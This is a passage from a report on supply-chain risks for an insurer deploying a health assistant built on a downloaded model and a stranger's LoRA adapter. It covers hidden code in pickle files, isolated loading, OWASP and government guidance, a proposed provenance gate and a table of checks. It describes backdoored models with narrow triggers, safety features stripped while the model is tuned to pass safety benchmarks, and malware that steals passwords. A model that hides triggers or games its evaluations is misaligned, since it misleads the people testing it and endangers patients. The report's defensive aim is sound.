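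A clean run gives no assurance about backdoors either. Published benchmarks are even less reliable, because a supplier can train a model to pass them. OWASP gives the hypothetical example of an attacker who removes a model's safety features, tunes it to do well in insurance and on safety benchmarks, and adds a few narrow triggers. The insurer should write its own test questions and keep them private.

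A good set would include questions the assistant should refuse or pass to the nurse line. The engineers should run it with and without the adapter, since differences in the answers would show what the adapter changed.

### Isolation when loading

Isolation limits the damage if the other checks have missed something. The engineers could open the pickle file on a spare machine with no network connection, no stored passwords and no member data. They would save the adapter's numbers as a safetensors file, copy only that file to the server, and wipe the machine. The hidden code might still run, but it could not read the claims database or send it abroad.

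Code in the pickle file could also change the numbers while the machine saves them. The engineers therefore have to run their behavioural tests on the converted file, even if they have already tested the original.

The production server needs limits too. Tan and colleagues recommend giving it the fewest permissions it can work with, restricting its outgoing connections and file access, and keeping central logs. The insurer can cut off the server's internet access once its files are in place. If the server downloads models at startup, its connection to Hugging Face has to stay open, and the malicious code that the ARTEX agent published sent stolen passwords there.

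None of this affects what the assistant tells members.

### What voluntary guidance recommends

OWASP recommends nearly all of these checks. It tells integrators to vet suppliers, use only models from verifiable sources, check hashes and signatures, keep a signed inventory, patch old software, and test models by trying to make them misbehave. It also warns specifically about LoRA adapters, which most general security advice doesn't do.

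Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US make similar recommendations in guidance that Australia's national cybersecurity centre published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026 (ASD's ACSC, 2025). NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* contains the same text. The agencies advise organisations to require bills of materials from suppliers, put security terms in contracts, keep a register of approved model versions, and repeat performance tests over time. They also warn that a test is worthless if someone has tampered with the reference answers.

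The agencies and OWASP differ on some details that matter to the insurer. The agencies recommend file formats that can't run code and say these rarely have significant drawbacks, while OWASP's list of measures doesn't cover formats. OWASP discusses adapters specifically, while the agencies discuss models in general. Neither mentions chat templates.

The agencies also let each organisation prioritise measures based on its own risk assessment. That is reasonable for guidance meant to suit both a bank and a two-person team. But an insurer that never checked a signature could still claim to follow the guidance if it had written down why signatures were a low priority.

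The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is firmer, assigning duties to particular roles and using "shall" for most of them. Developers shall publish hashes for the model components they release, which integrators need to verify their copies. Anyone who builds with or operates a poorly documented component shall justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and put controls in place. They shall also re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use.

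ETSI, a European standards organisation, based its standard EN 304 223 on the UK code, and the principles are largely the same. These two documents come closest to setting a requirement for the insurer's adapter. Either would require the engineers to explain in writing why they chose a stranger's file, and an auditor could ask to see the explanation. But both documents are voluntary, and the stranger has signed no contract that adopts them.

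### Holding back files that arrive without evidence

In March 2026, Tan and colleagues proposed turning such advice into an automatic gate between the internet and an organisation's systems. The supplier would attach two sets of signed claims to each file. Training claims would cover the data, code, software versions and settings that produced it. Release claims would cover its exact identity, its format, any code inside it, scan results and the permissions it needs.

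Each claim would include the hash of the file it describes. When a file arrived, the gate would:

1. check its format and load it only in a safe way;
2. verify any signatures and provenance claims;
3. scan the file and any software packages that came with it;
4. consider evidence from a trial run, if the organisation has tools for one;
5. allow the file, quarantine it or block it, and record the reasons.

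In one example, a team downloads a model in an unsafe format with no signature. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing, such as a safer format or proof of origin. If a trial run then shows the file starting unexpected programs or contacting outside servers, the gate blocks the model.

Tan and colleagues had not tested the gate when they published the idea. Their four-page paper proposes testing it on a compromised software package, malicious files from Hugging Face and backdoored models. They intend to measure how much it slows people down and how often it holds up harmless files. They don't expect it to catch every backdoor.

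The main practical difficulty is that hardly any file would arrive with the full set of claims. None of the 198 popular GGUF repositories recorded how to reproduce its files, and developers name the training data for few models. A strict gate would quarantine almost everything, and engineers under pressure would soon start approving files without reading why they were quarantined. A dishonest supplier's files might still pass if they were signed and well documented.

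It would be more realistic to start with claims that suppliers can make easily and integrators can verify, such as the file's format and whether it contains code. A false claim about training data would be hard to detect, but if a known company had signed it, the insurer would at least have evidence against that company.

### Depending on one hub

The insurer's base model, adapter, tokenizer, template and scan results all came from Hugging Face. If the engineers took their hashes from there too, they would be relying on the site to verify its own files. Many others are in the same position, since the site had 13 million users in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026).

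In the July 2026 intrusion, the intruder obtained several of Hugging Face's service credentials. OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had been involved (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its published software was clean. According to Elastic's summary of the company's findings, the only customer content the intruder reached was a set of solutions to cybersecurity exercises in five datasets. Integrators therefore seem to have escaped harm.

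But most of them had to take the company's word for it. An integrator that had kept its own hashes could have checked its files against them in an afternoon. The others had only the hub's current hashes, which an intruder able to replace a model might also be able to replace. Nothing suggests that this intruder did so, but the engineers would want to be able to check for themselves.

Integrators can reduce their dependence on the model hub by keeping a copy of every approved file on their own storage and having the server load only from there. The base model takes up 16 gigabytes, so storing it costs very little. Local copies also protect integrators if a model disappears from the hub. OWASP describes how an attacker could exploit the removal of a popular model called WizardLM by publishing a fake containing malware under the same name.

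When Hugging Face disables a malicious repository, the insurer's private copy keeps working, so an engineer has to follow security notices and remove bad files. Hashes and public keys should come from outside the hub where possible, such as from the developer's website or Sigstore's public log of signing events.

### The insurer's checks

The effort in this table is a rough guess for two engineers who haven't done this before.

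| Part | Check | What it catches | What it misses | Rough effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Compare hashes or a signature with the developer's own | An altered or fake copy | Anything the developer did or left out | One hour |
| Base model | Send it requests it should refuse, with no adapter or filter | Missing or removed safety training | Rare failures and poisoned facts | Half a day |
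| Adapter file | Convert it from pickle on an isolated machine | Theft by hidden code | A backdoor in the weights | Half a day |
| Adapter's behaviour | Run private tests with and without it, at the precision used in service | Weakened refusals and common mistakes | Triggers nobody thought to try | Three days, then one for each change |
| Tokenizer and configuration | Compare hashes with the developer's files | Swapped words and links to outside code | Faults in the originals | One hour |
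| Chat template | Read it, then print the exact text the model receives | Wrong markers and obvious added instructions | A well-disguised condition | Two hours |
| Inference server | Update it, turn on authentication, and try to reach it from outside | Known flaws and open ports | Flaws nobody has reported | One day, then an hour a week |
| Output filter | Install one, feed it dangerous replies, then crash it on purpose | A missing filter, or one that fails without stopping replies | Subtle errors in doses | One week |
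| All parts | List every file with its source, version and hash | Unnoticed changes, and parts with newly announced flaws | Faults nobody has found | Half a day |

The initial work takes one person about eleven working days, most of them spent on the filter and the adapter. The filter is worth the time, but the adapter is harder to justify because the engineers still won't know after three days of testing whether it has a backdoor.

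The engineers could train their own adapter instead. The stranger's adapter took an estimated 4.8 × 10^17 operations to train, which a data-centre graphics processor running at 2 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in about 40 minutes. Collecting good examples would take far longer, perhaps weeks, and some of them should show the assistant declining to recommend a dose. The engineers would still have to test their adapter, since it could weaken the model's refusals too, but they would know what was in the training data.
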